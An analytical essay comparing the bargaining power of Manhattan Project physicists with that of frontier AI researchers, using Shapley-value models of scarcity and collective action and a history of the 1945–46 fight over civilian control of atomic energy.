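# The political leverage of indispensable scientists, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

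## What leverage means, and how physicists and AI researchers came to have it

Scientists have political leverage when they can influence a government or an employer because they have knowledge that it needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The best-known case is the physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons for the United States during the Second World War, in the secret Manhattan Project. After the war some of them advised presidents and campaigned over atomic legislation, and the government shut some of them out of secret work. In the mid-2020s several writers argued that researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, have similar leverage. They reasoned that few people can do this work, so those few could change what their employers do, and perhaps what governments do.

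### Leverage, authority and alarm

Leverage is the ability to change what a government or employer does because it needs something a person can give or withhold. Workers have leverage only if they would be missed and are free to stop working. A conscript, for example, may do vital work but have no lawful way to stop.

People are indispensable when their employer or the state cannot replace them within the time and at the cost it will accept. A plumber is therefore more indispensable when water is coming through the ceiling at midnight than when a tap is dripping. A government at war will tolerate little delay, which makes its current staff hard to replace, but it will also pay almost anything, which helps it find or train substitutes.

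Scientists also have influence that does not depend on withholding work. Expert authority comes from being believed on technical matters, and a retired weapons designer with no work left to withhold may still have plenty of it. Scientists may also start, but do not control, public alarm, which leads voters, journalists and legislators to press the government to act.

The clearest AI example of a threat to withhold work dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, counts the episode as evidence that AI staff hold unusual power. In Washington in late 1945, scientists' influence rested more on their authority as experts. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a Senate committee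 spent most of that November and December learning about physics and atomic energy with scientists' help. The scientists' campaign also had allies whose influence did not depend on laboratory work, including the League of Women Voters.

The distinction matters because leverage and authority fail in different ways. Scientists lose leverage when their employer finds a substitute. Authority can outlast a job, but an opponent can weaken it by attacking the speaker's motives. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, asked for limits on their own industry. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Few people in AI have more standing than the two chief executives,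 but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. The case applies only partly to researchers, because most of them have smaller commercial interests than executives, or none.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of how dissatisfied people behave. They can use exit, which means leaving or refusing to take part, or voice, which means trying to change a decision by advice, protest or public argument. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of a public school in decline. Affluent parents exit by moving their children to private schools, and the parents who remain use voice by going to school board meetings and writing letters.

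In the school example, the parents who leave tend to be the ones the board would have listened to, so their exit weakens the voice of everyone who stays. A laboratory whose most worried researchers resign may likewise keep a staff that worries less. The Brookings commentary plays down this risk, arguing that others, often with similar ideas, will replace those who resign. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary, describes voice as often the more difficult and stressful choice.

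The threat of resignations can give criticism more influence than actual resignations do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that public criticism moves these companies partly because they are scared that their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would hurt hiring and retention. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so this is an advocate's reading of the record. But the mechanism is plausible, because the possibility of resignations gives a company a reason to listen to its critics.

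### Tacit and codified knowledge

How hard people are to replace depends a good deal on whether others can use their knowledge without them. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement learned by doing and from colleagues, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody can. An experienced baker, for example, knows by touch when to stop kneading dough. Codification turns such skill into documents, software, procedures or data that others can use. A recipe with weights and timings codifies part of what the baker knows, and a bread machine codifies enough of it that a household can make bread without him.

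When employees leave, their employer loses their tacit knowledge but keeps whatever they have codified. The Brookings commentary describes AI researchers who manage unprecedented clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and know in detail how the hardware behaves. Much of this knowledge sounds tacit, but the commentary does not test how much of it is, or how long it will remain so.

### The Manhattan Project

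In 1939 the US government had no staff who could judge whether an atomic bomb was possible. It depended on university physicists, several of them refugees from Europe, who brought the idea to its attention. The physicists therefore had authority as experts before they had leverage, because they first had to persuade the government that it needed them.

The Army ran the resulting project through its Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. Contractors employed most of the workforce, with industrial firms running the plants and universities running the main laboratories. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from the project's once-secret personnel history. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that total hires reached about 610,000 by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000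 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

Workers can quit a project in large numbers without stopping it or objecting to its purpose. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, monthly turnover averaged 20%, and three workers resigned for every one the managers discharged, but the project continued. Wellerstein also gives the reasons for those resignations, including illness (26%), moving elsewhere (19%), another job (14%) and poor working conditions (13%). The full list adds up to 100% and does not include objection to the bomb.

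Only the Manhattan Project's officials and top scientists knew what it was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that many workers found out from radio reports of Hiroshima. This secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House backed him.

Yet labour in general was scarce. The Manhattan District's official history describes recruiting during "a critical shortage of manpower" and names suitable living and working conditions among the District's concerns. Workers may well have got better conditions because they were scarce, but they got no say over the weapon. Leverage is always over something in particular, and a group can have it over pay or housing without having any over policy.

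Unlike the construction crews, the senior physicists were both hard to replace and aware of what they were making. But the state also had strong leverage, because it could spend heavily and conscript people. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's wartime cost at $2 billion, compared with about $3 billion for the B-29 bomber. Wellerstein notes that young scientists at Los Alamos needed deferments to stay out of the draft, so they might have had to join the Army if they left the laboratory.

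### The frontier AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other leading AI developers are private. Anthropic is the easiest to describe, because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell its shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a headcount from the prospectus of about 5,300 at the end of September. That is more than double the staff of wartime Los Alamos and about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The 4% figure understates Anthropic's relative size, though, because the project's total included the people who built and ran the plants, whereas Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies, whose workers are not on its payroll.

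Only a fraction of those 5,300 people can push the technology forward. The Brookings commentary quotes an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. It also reports pay packages of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers. By autumn 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* valued good researchers at tens of millions of dollars each. The post argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what labour law required. It also warns that AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers, could start to make those researchers obsolete within a year.

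Researchers are one of several things these companies cannot do without. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion (thezvi counts roughly $800 billion for computing). The larger figure is about $170 million per employee. Commitments on this scale make a stoppage by researchers very expensive, which ought to raise the researchers' leverage, but they also give the company a strong reason to find ways of using its chips with fewer people. Suppliers have leverage too, because Anthropic depends on chips made in Taiwan and on cloud companies that sell rival AI models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

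Anthropic's researchers also lack formal control of their company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and other employees receive shares that can vote only on "certain limited matters". Any influence researchers have over the company's main decisions must therefore come mostly from being needed or being believed.

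### Timeline, 1939 to December 2026

The 2026 entries draw partly on three further sources. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of several AI companies. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported on the statement when it appeared. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's stock market listing and the statements that followed it.

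| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, on the possibility of an atomic bomb |
| August 1942 | The Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District; Groves takes command in September |
| June 1944 | The project's workforce peaks at 125,310 |
| July 1945 | The project tests its first bomb; some of its scientists petition President Truman over the use of the weapon against Japan |
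| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| October 1945 | Truman urges Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill on atomic energy; many project scientists campaign against it |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which gives control to a civilian commission from January 1947 |
| 1954 | The Atomic Energy Commission, after a hearing, strips J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos, of his security clearance (official permission to see classified information) |
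| 1957 | President Eisenhower creates the President's Science Advisory Committee |
| 1973 | President Nixon abolishes the committee |
| 2018 | Google staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage; Google decides not to renew it |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and, after the staff revolt, takes him back |
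| 28 July 2026 | Stan reports that 1,134 AI company employees have asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research; the count on *Pacing the Frontier* later reaches 1,171 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman agrees within hours |
| 29 September 2026 | Leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus |
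| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange and raises $81.3 billion, according to UA.News |
| Late November 2026 | Axios reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes a second essay and discloses a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model; Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose shared limits on superintelligence |
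| Early December 2026 | Congress has passed no law in response |

### Two questions and the evidence for them

Whether AI researchers have leverage comparable to the physicists' depends partly on whom they are trying to influence. The physicists worked, directly or through a contractor, for the government whose policy they hoped to change. An AI researcher who persuades a private employer has not yet changed what any government does.

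No single kind of evidence settles either question. Historians can establish the order of events, but a concession that follows a protest may have nothing to do with it. At the end of November 2026, for example, Axios reported the alarm among staff, and within days Amodei disclosed the training delay. The decision may well predate the article, because the company had moved the start of training from November to January. Amodei's own explanation, as UA.News relays it, was that Anthropic now wanted a higher standard of safety before training the next generation of models. The announcement also came eleven days after the share listing. Private pressure from staff may have mattered a great deal, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

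High pay is better evidence that a researcher's skills are scarce than that the researcher has power. A company may offer a researcher $5 million a year and still refuse them any say over military contracts or release dates.

Company filings need careful reading because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to retain key staff, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. But according to Mint, the prospectus contains 88 risk factors over 93 pages, so the warning is weak evidence that the company depends on those staff. Anthropic also claims in the filing that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, which bears on how long the leverage lasts. That is the company's own figure, given to prospective shareholders, and a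 count of code contributions does not show how much of the research judgement still came from people.

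## Theory: how scarcity, substitutes and organisation set bargaining power

The value of being one of a few people who can do a job depends on the setting. A small model from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do, shows what affects that value and roughly estimates it.

### One employer and n researchers

An employer wants to carry out a project worth V. There are n researchers who can do the work, and we treat them as interchangeable for now. The project can go ahead with any k of them but no fewer, and we call k the quorum. The researchers cannot do the project without the employer, who supplies something essential, such as a reactor or a data centre.

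The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s, is one way of dividing V between them. If the parties arrive one at a time, each can be credited with whatever its arrival adds to what those already there could achieve. A party's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival.

A restaurant owner needs one cook, in a town that has two. The three can arrive in six orders. In four of these, at least one cook arrives before the owner, so the restaurant can open when the owner arrives, and the owner receives V. In the other two, the owner arrives first and the next cook to arrive receives V. The owner's value is therefore two thirds of V, and the cooks share the remaining third.

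The general case works the same way. The employer is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places in the order, so it is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of researchers up to n already there. If it finds k or more, the project can start and the employer receives V. That happens in n − k + 1 of the n + 1 cases. In the other k cases the project has to wait for one more researcher, who receives V instead. The researchers' joint share of V is therefore:

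k / (n + 1)

Each researcher expects an equal share of that. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) solves a broader version with a landlord and landless peasants, where the harvest grows as more peasants work. The formula above is the special case in which the harvest is zero until the kth peasant arrives and full from then on.

| Pool (n) | Quorum (k) | Researchers' joint share | Share per researcher | Refusals that would stop the project |
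|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 9.1% | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 48% | 2.4% | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 91 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 19 |

The last column can be calculated without bargaining theory. A project stops only when fewer than k people are willing to work on it, which takes n − k + 1 refusals.

An employer or a government can weaken researchers' leverage by training more people, which raises n, the number able to do the work, or by finding a way to do the work with fewer, which lowers k, the quorum needed. Starting from 20 researchers and a quorum of 10, cutting the quorum to 2 weakens their leverage about as much as enlarging the pool to 100. Training is usually slow, since a doctorate takes years. How fast AI systems might lower the quorum in AI research is an empirical question. Codifying expert knowledge can both raise n and lower k, because a good manual lets newcomers do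 the job and lets each expert do more of it.

The pool also depends on the deadline, because today's students count in n only if the employer can wait for them to qualify.

### How far to trust the percentages

Other theories of bargaining give the researchers much less. If the project needs 10 researchers and there are 11, the Shapley formula gives the 11 a combined 83% of V. Under what Shapley calls pure competition, each worker earns only what the last worker adds. The eleventh researcher adds nothing, so all 11 earn nothing.

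*Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) reaches a similarly harsh result by modelling a seller who negotiates with buyers one at a time, can trade with only some of them, and can turn to the next whenever talks stall. If the buyers are identical and there is at least one to spare, the seller gets all the gains when delay barely reduces the value of a deal. Unlike in a weapons project, each of the seller's deals is worth something by itself, but an employer with a spare candidate can make the same threat to go elsewhere.

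Shapley's figure is higher because it gives people credit for what they could do together. His example is a market in left and right gloves that are worth money only in pairs. If there is one more right glove than left, competition makes right gloves worthless. But if the owners of right gloves arranged for two of them to withdraw, left gloves would be in surplus instead. Whether 11 researchers end up closer to 83% or to nothing therefore depends a good deal on whether they can act together.

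The order of negotiation may matter too. Economists long relied on a model by Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel to show that a firm bargaining with its workers one at a time would pay them Shapley values. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019), in *Intra firm bargaining and shapley values*, found that workers who bargain earlier in that model get more than those who bargain later, so the firm does not pay Shapley values. They built a different procedure, the "Rolodex game", that does produce them. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as illustrations. The direction of the effects is more reliable, since researchers in these models never gain from having more substitutes or lose when more researchers are needed.

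### Bargaining as a bloc

If all n researchers agree to work together or not at all, the employer faces one party instead of n, and neither side can do anything without the other. Each arrives second in half of the possible orders, so the bloc's share is 50% whatever n and k are. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) explains that other bargaining models also usually give two parties an even split, but that no step-by-step model for more than two parties has become standard.

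In this model, forming a bloc raises the researchers' joint share when the quorum is less than about half the pool. With 100 researchers and a quorum of 10, it raises their share from 10% to 50%. With 10 researchers who are all essential, it lowers their share from 91% to 50%, because the employer then has to satisfy one bloc instead of ten people who each hold a veto.

It is well established in economics that whether groups gain by bargaining together depends on how far they substitute for or complement one another. In the model in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988), two groups of workers form a joint union if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and separate unions if the groups complement each other. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* gives a more general condition for when parties gain by merging under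 Shapley-style bargaining, which also depends on how far they complement one another.

In Germany, pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers left joint bargaining with larger unions to negotiate alone, and the train drivers fought Deutsche Bahn for almost a year over it. *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (Upmann and Müller, 2013) uses a model to explain such splits. In the model, at least one group always does better alone, and the employer earns lower profits when it faces two unions, which would explain why employers opposed the breakaways. A small group of top AI researchers might likewise expect to do better alone than in a union open to everyone at their company.

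A bloc can leave its members worse off if only some researchers join. In the earlier example, with a pool of 100 and a quorum of 10, suppose 50 researchers form a bloc and the other 50 bargain alone. The bloc's Shapley value is about 2% of V, down from the 5% its members had together before they organised. The 50 outsiders' combined share rises from 5% to about 15%, because fewer researchers can now be hired individually. A bloc large enough to staff the project itself has to reach 75 of the 100 researchers before its members gain from forming it.

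This is a free-rider problem, in which people benefit from an effort they have not joined. It is worst where researchers are plentiful, which is also where they most need to organise. The problem eases if members can bring in nearly everyone. With 91 members, the bloc can stop the project, its share reaches 50%, and the nine outsiders get nothing.

Unequal talent is a further obstacle to joining a union. In the model in *The Union Threat* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2012), collective bargaining lowers profits and narrows the spread of pay, so the highest-paid workers have less reason to join than their lower-paid colleagues. Non-union firms in the model also change whom they hire to keep unions out. But the possibility of a union can help people who never join one, because some employers match union wages to keep their own staff from organising. *The Impact of Unions on Non-union Wage Setting*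 (Green, Sand and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its estimates.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one employer, but a frontier AI researcher can often take a job with a competitor. Suppose two companies could each run the project and the researchers form a complete bloc. The bloc then misses out only if it arrives first of the three parties, so its share rises from a half to two thirds. Outside offers help researchers most when the rival has the same equipment, and much less when they object to something every company does.

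The two sides also lose different amounts from delay. A company loses a lot of money while its chips sit idle, and a well-paid researcher may have savings to live on. But a researcher who cannot bear much risk is in a weaker position. In Rasmusen's model, bargaining hard always risks ending the talks, and the more risk-averse side settles for less.

Shapley stated that his method assumes threats do almost no harm to the people who make them. That assumption fits scientists badly. A young physicist who left wartime Los Alamos could lose his draft deferment, and an AI researcher who resigns may lose unvested shares. If carrying out a threat would hurt the scientists as much as the employer, the employer may not believe it.

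The model's largest omission is disagreement about the project itself, since everyone in it wants the work to go ahead and argues only over the proceeds. A researcher who thinks the project is dangerous may want it stopped, slowed or kept from the military, and no share of V would make up for failing at that. They need other people to refuse too. With 100 researchers and a quorum of 10, 90 could refuse on principle and the work could still go on.

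Shapley's method also assumes that the parties can freely transfer value to each other as money. A say over policy is harder to transfer. An employer that would lose more by giving up a military contract than by doubling salaries will offer to double salaries. Upmann and Müller point out that unions often negotiate over working conditions, staffing rules and job guarantees as well as wages. But these are still terms of employment, while decisions about what to build or when to release it belong to whoever controls the company.

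The property-rights theory of the firm explains why control of a firm's assets is hard to bargain away. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) uses Shapley values to set the pay of staff who are hard to replace. In its model, the owner can deny anyone access to the firm's equipment and intellectual property, but nobody can own the workers' skills, so they can always stop working. Researchers can thus withhold their labour but cannot direct the equipment, which gives them more power to obstruct a policy than to make one.

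### Belfield's analysis of 2020

Almost three years before ChatGPT's release, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined why AI researchers had won some of their campaigns over military work and safety, and whether they would keep winning. Belfield concluded that their success had depended on a shared culture and on high demand for a limited supply of talent. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind: "There aren't enough researchers to go around".

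One of Belfield's two frameworks treats researchers as workers who bargain with management. He thought most of the conditions for success favoured them. The companies sold to the public, so bad publicity hurt them, and their products needed constant upkeep. The companies could not easily hire replacements or carry on with a skeleton crew. Researchers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. A lack of unions weakened the researchers' position, as did non-disclosure agreements that could keep people quiet even after they left.

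His other framework is the epistemic community, a network of professionals whose knowledge gives them a recognised claim to advise on policy. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on such groups, Haas (1992) lists four things that members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Economists who agree that a bank run is coming and want deposits insured might qualify, but shared qualifications alone would not be enough.

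*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013), which Belfield drew on, collects earlier scholars' findings about when such communities persuade. Experts do better when an issue is uncertain and politically prominent, when they can reach decision-makers, and when good data exist. They also do better when they get involved before positions harden and are more united than their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers met all these conditions in 2020. He expected them to keep their access but have less opportunity to influence decisions as the subject became less new and more political.

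He left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand, and whether a larger community, whose members had not all attended the same small conferences, would hold together. The estimates of the talent pool he cited already ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Researchers can now examine the question of supply using data on pay and hiring, and the question of unity using the campaigns of the 2020s, although signing a statement, as 1,171 AI company employees eventually did in 2026, is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

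Belfield's forecast of a more political debate has held up so far, as Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei suggests. His expectation that companies would keep depending on highly skilled staff looks most likely to prove wrong. He thought this dependence might change slightly if companies moved from research towards routine implementation. In the model's terms, he gave a lot of thought to a growing pool but very little to a falling quorum, and he did not discuss AI systems doing the research themselves.

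Belfield's evidence is also limited, because he was assessing a community he belonged to and his judgements that conditions were favourable are mostly qualitative. He defined the "AI community" broadly enough to include graduate students and campaigners, whose refusal to work would not stop any company's project. His two frameworks also often explain the same success. For example, Google may have dropped Project Maven because it feared losing staff, because the staff persuaded it, or because the publicity was bad.

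### The case that scarcity matters less

Much of the research on expert influence barely mentions withholding work. In Haas's account, leaders turn to experts because they do not understand a problem well enough to know where their interests lie, often after a crisis has shown that the old policies do not work. The experts then shape how governments see the choice. Cross describes how specialists in services trade, without going on strike, persuaded governments that had not thought of services as trade to bring them into world trade talks.

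Cross reports that the specialists' influence waned once governments had accepted the idea of trade in services. Experts who teach a government what they know may make themselves less necessary, much as workers do when they write down their methods.

Haas acknowledges that international and domestic power constrain what experts can achieve, and that politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps. He reports that studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found slight and passing influence at best. He also notes an old suspicion in political science that leaders take technical advice mainly when it helps them do what they already wanted. In the later *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities*, Haas (2001) ties experts' success to persuading others, gaining influence in important institutions, and keeping it over time.

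According to Cross's summary, the critics James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop hold that experts get their way only as part of a political coalition, and end up bargaining like everyone else. On this view, a scientist with a senator on her side has more influence than one who is hard to replace. Cross accepts that the political setting matters but puts more weight on whether the experts are united and professional, because a united group appears to have reached agreement through reasoning.

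The two accounts differ most clearly on how the number of scientists affects their influence. Training a thousand more physicists weakens the existing ones if influence comes from scarcity, but can only help if influence comes from being believed and the new physicists agree with them. A few physicists willing to build a weapon make no difference to a strike if the project needs many more, but a single eminent one may be enough to undermine the group's credibility by letting a politician say that the experts disagree.

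Influence based on scarcity should peak while a government is waiting for something only the scientists can deliver, whereas influence based on authority should peak when politicians are confused and looking for allies. By the autumn of 1945 the United States had its bomb and the war was over, so it needed the physicists less urgently than a year earlier. But Congress was about to legislate on atomic energy, which few of its members understood. If the physicists influenced policy more then than during the war, that would count against scarcity as the main source of their influence.

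## The 1945–46 campaign for civilian control of atomic energy

Several scientists tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb while the Manhattan Project still needed them, and they failed each time. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the weapon, hoping to prevent an arms race. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard study of the scientists' movement, recounts that the two leaders dismissed his idea in September. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard had helped build the first nuclear reactor, made two more attempts in the summer of 1945.

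### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, briefed its staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which was advising Truman on the bomb. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the briefing led to a flurry of activity. On 11 June a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck finished a secret report to the government.

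In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which proved about right when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They argued that safety required an international agreement, and feared that bombing Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. For readers who thought an agreement hopeless, they added that the United States should at least delay the arms race by not revealing that the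 bomb worked.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton made up the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts, and the committee kept to its plan. The panel was also the scientists' official link to policy makers, so the dissenters depended on colleagues who were more powerful and disagreed with them.

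Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July he and 69 others at Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asking Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. This was milder than Szilard's first version, which had opposed any use.

Truman never saw Szilard's petition. General Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so it went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves did not send it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, until August, and Stimson's assistant filed it. At Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, the Army stopped people from circulating the petition. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no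 business applying political pressure of that kind.

Neither document contained a threat. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), Szilard reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, but he did not ask anyone to stop working.

A threat from Chicago would probably have been weak. The laboratory had built its reactor in 1942, and by July 1945 the most urgent work was at Los Alamos. Twenty of the petition's 70 signatories were junior scientists or research assistants, and several others were biologists. Few of them can have been indispensable to the Army that month. Two lists in the Army's files, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition, infers from the lists' contents that officials used them to retaliate.

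Most of the people best placed to delay the bomb did not want to. According to the CERN Courier, few workers at Los Alamos questioned whether they should continue, even with Germany close to defeat. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, was a rare exception.

### The May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, scientists could discuss the bomb in public, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department already had a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support.

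The bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. Military officers could hold either post, and some Chicago scientists expected the Army to fill one and the Navy the other. The commission would have had power over research on nuclear fission at any scale. Breaches of security could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or 30 years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger American interests. Drueding nonetheless calls the bill "not an overt power-grab", because it required no military appointments. Critics objected to these provisions, but they objected at least as much that the bill offered little on peaceful uses and did not allow for a future international agreement.

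May gave the bill one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only supporters, including Groves. Szilard brought copies to Chicago at about the same time, and within days scientists at the other laboratories were debating it. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, but not Compton, signed a telegram for publication endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had been visiting Chicago, wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos that he believed "these worthy men were duped".

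The split reflected the scientists' wartime experience. The leaders had worked with officials for years and trusted them, and they wanted a law quickly so that research could resume. Junior scientists had mostly known the Army through its rules. Opposition to the bill was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had kept scientists from discussing their work with one another. Oppenheimer had won more freedom for his staff at Los Alamos, and many there were willing to trust him on the bill. On 16 October, Willy Higinbotham wrote from Los Alamos, "There is no unanimity of opinion here yet" (quoted in Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

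May gave way to the protests and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Oppenheimer still wanted it passed, but he told one congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", which was close to what its opponents were saying.

By the end of the month, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. According to The National WWII Museum, it had a small office and one secretary. Of its 23 delegates in Washington that November, only six were 35 or older. The laboratories took turns sending people and agreed to meet senators three times a week. The scientists also wrote articles and urged supporters to write to Congress.

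Scientists were divided over the bill. On 23 October, 60 scientists, educators and civic leaders sent a telegram opposing it, but about 200 people in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter supporting it. The letter's signatories described themselves as "private citizens", as Compton had urged scientists to do when they spoke about politics, though the movement mostly ignored him.

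In late October the House Military Affairs Committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the bill's security rules. John Snyder, who ran the government's office for converting the economy to peacetime, sent Truman a critique of the bill. Truman's administration began to withdraw its support in early November, and by December the bill had so many opponents in the Senate that it never came up for discussion.

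### The McMahon bill and the spy scare

On 20 December Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill. He chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, which the physicist Edward Condon advised. The scientists had supplied many of the committee's witnesses. The new bill met all their objections to the old one, and they decided to support it fully.

The campaign went well at first. Truman endorsed a civilian commission in a letter that made front pages at the end of January 1946, and even the Secretary of War testified for civilian control in mid-February. The main objection came from Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal, who wanted a formal link between the commission and the armed forces.

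On 16 February news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. Letters to Congress in support of the bill dwindled almost overnight. Groves complained publicly of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". He may also have helped start the scare. In the notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the historian Gregg Herken names him as a possible source for a columnist's story about Soviet attempts to get atomic secrets.

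On 12 March Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican senator, proposed an amendment to create a military board that would advise the commission on anything the board thought relevant to national security. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington in response and won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff. Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment so that it covered only military uses of atomic energy. Some in the movement thought Hogness could have won a larger concession.

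The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, but with 71 amendments. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed most of the important amendments, and Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

### What the scientists asked for and what they got

The bill of December 1945 shows fairly well what the movement wanted at home. The table compares Drueding's description of the bill with the text of U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946).

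| Issue | Bill of December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Armed forces | No liaison body | A Military Liaison Committee, which the commission must consult on weapons matters and which can take disputes to the president through the service secretaries; an officer heads the weapons division |
| Information | Basic science free to circulate | All data on weapons, fissionable material and its use for power secret unless the commission releases them |
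| Penalties | No heavier than under existing espionage law | Up to death for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States |
| Production | Government monopoly on fissionable material | The same |
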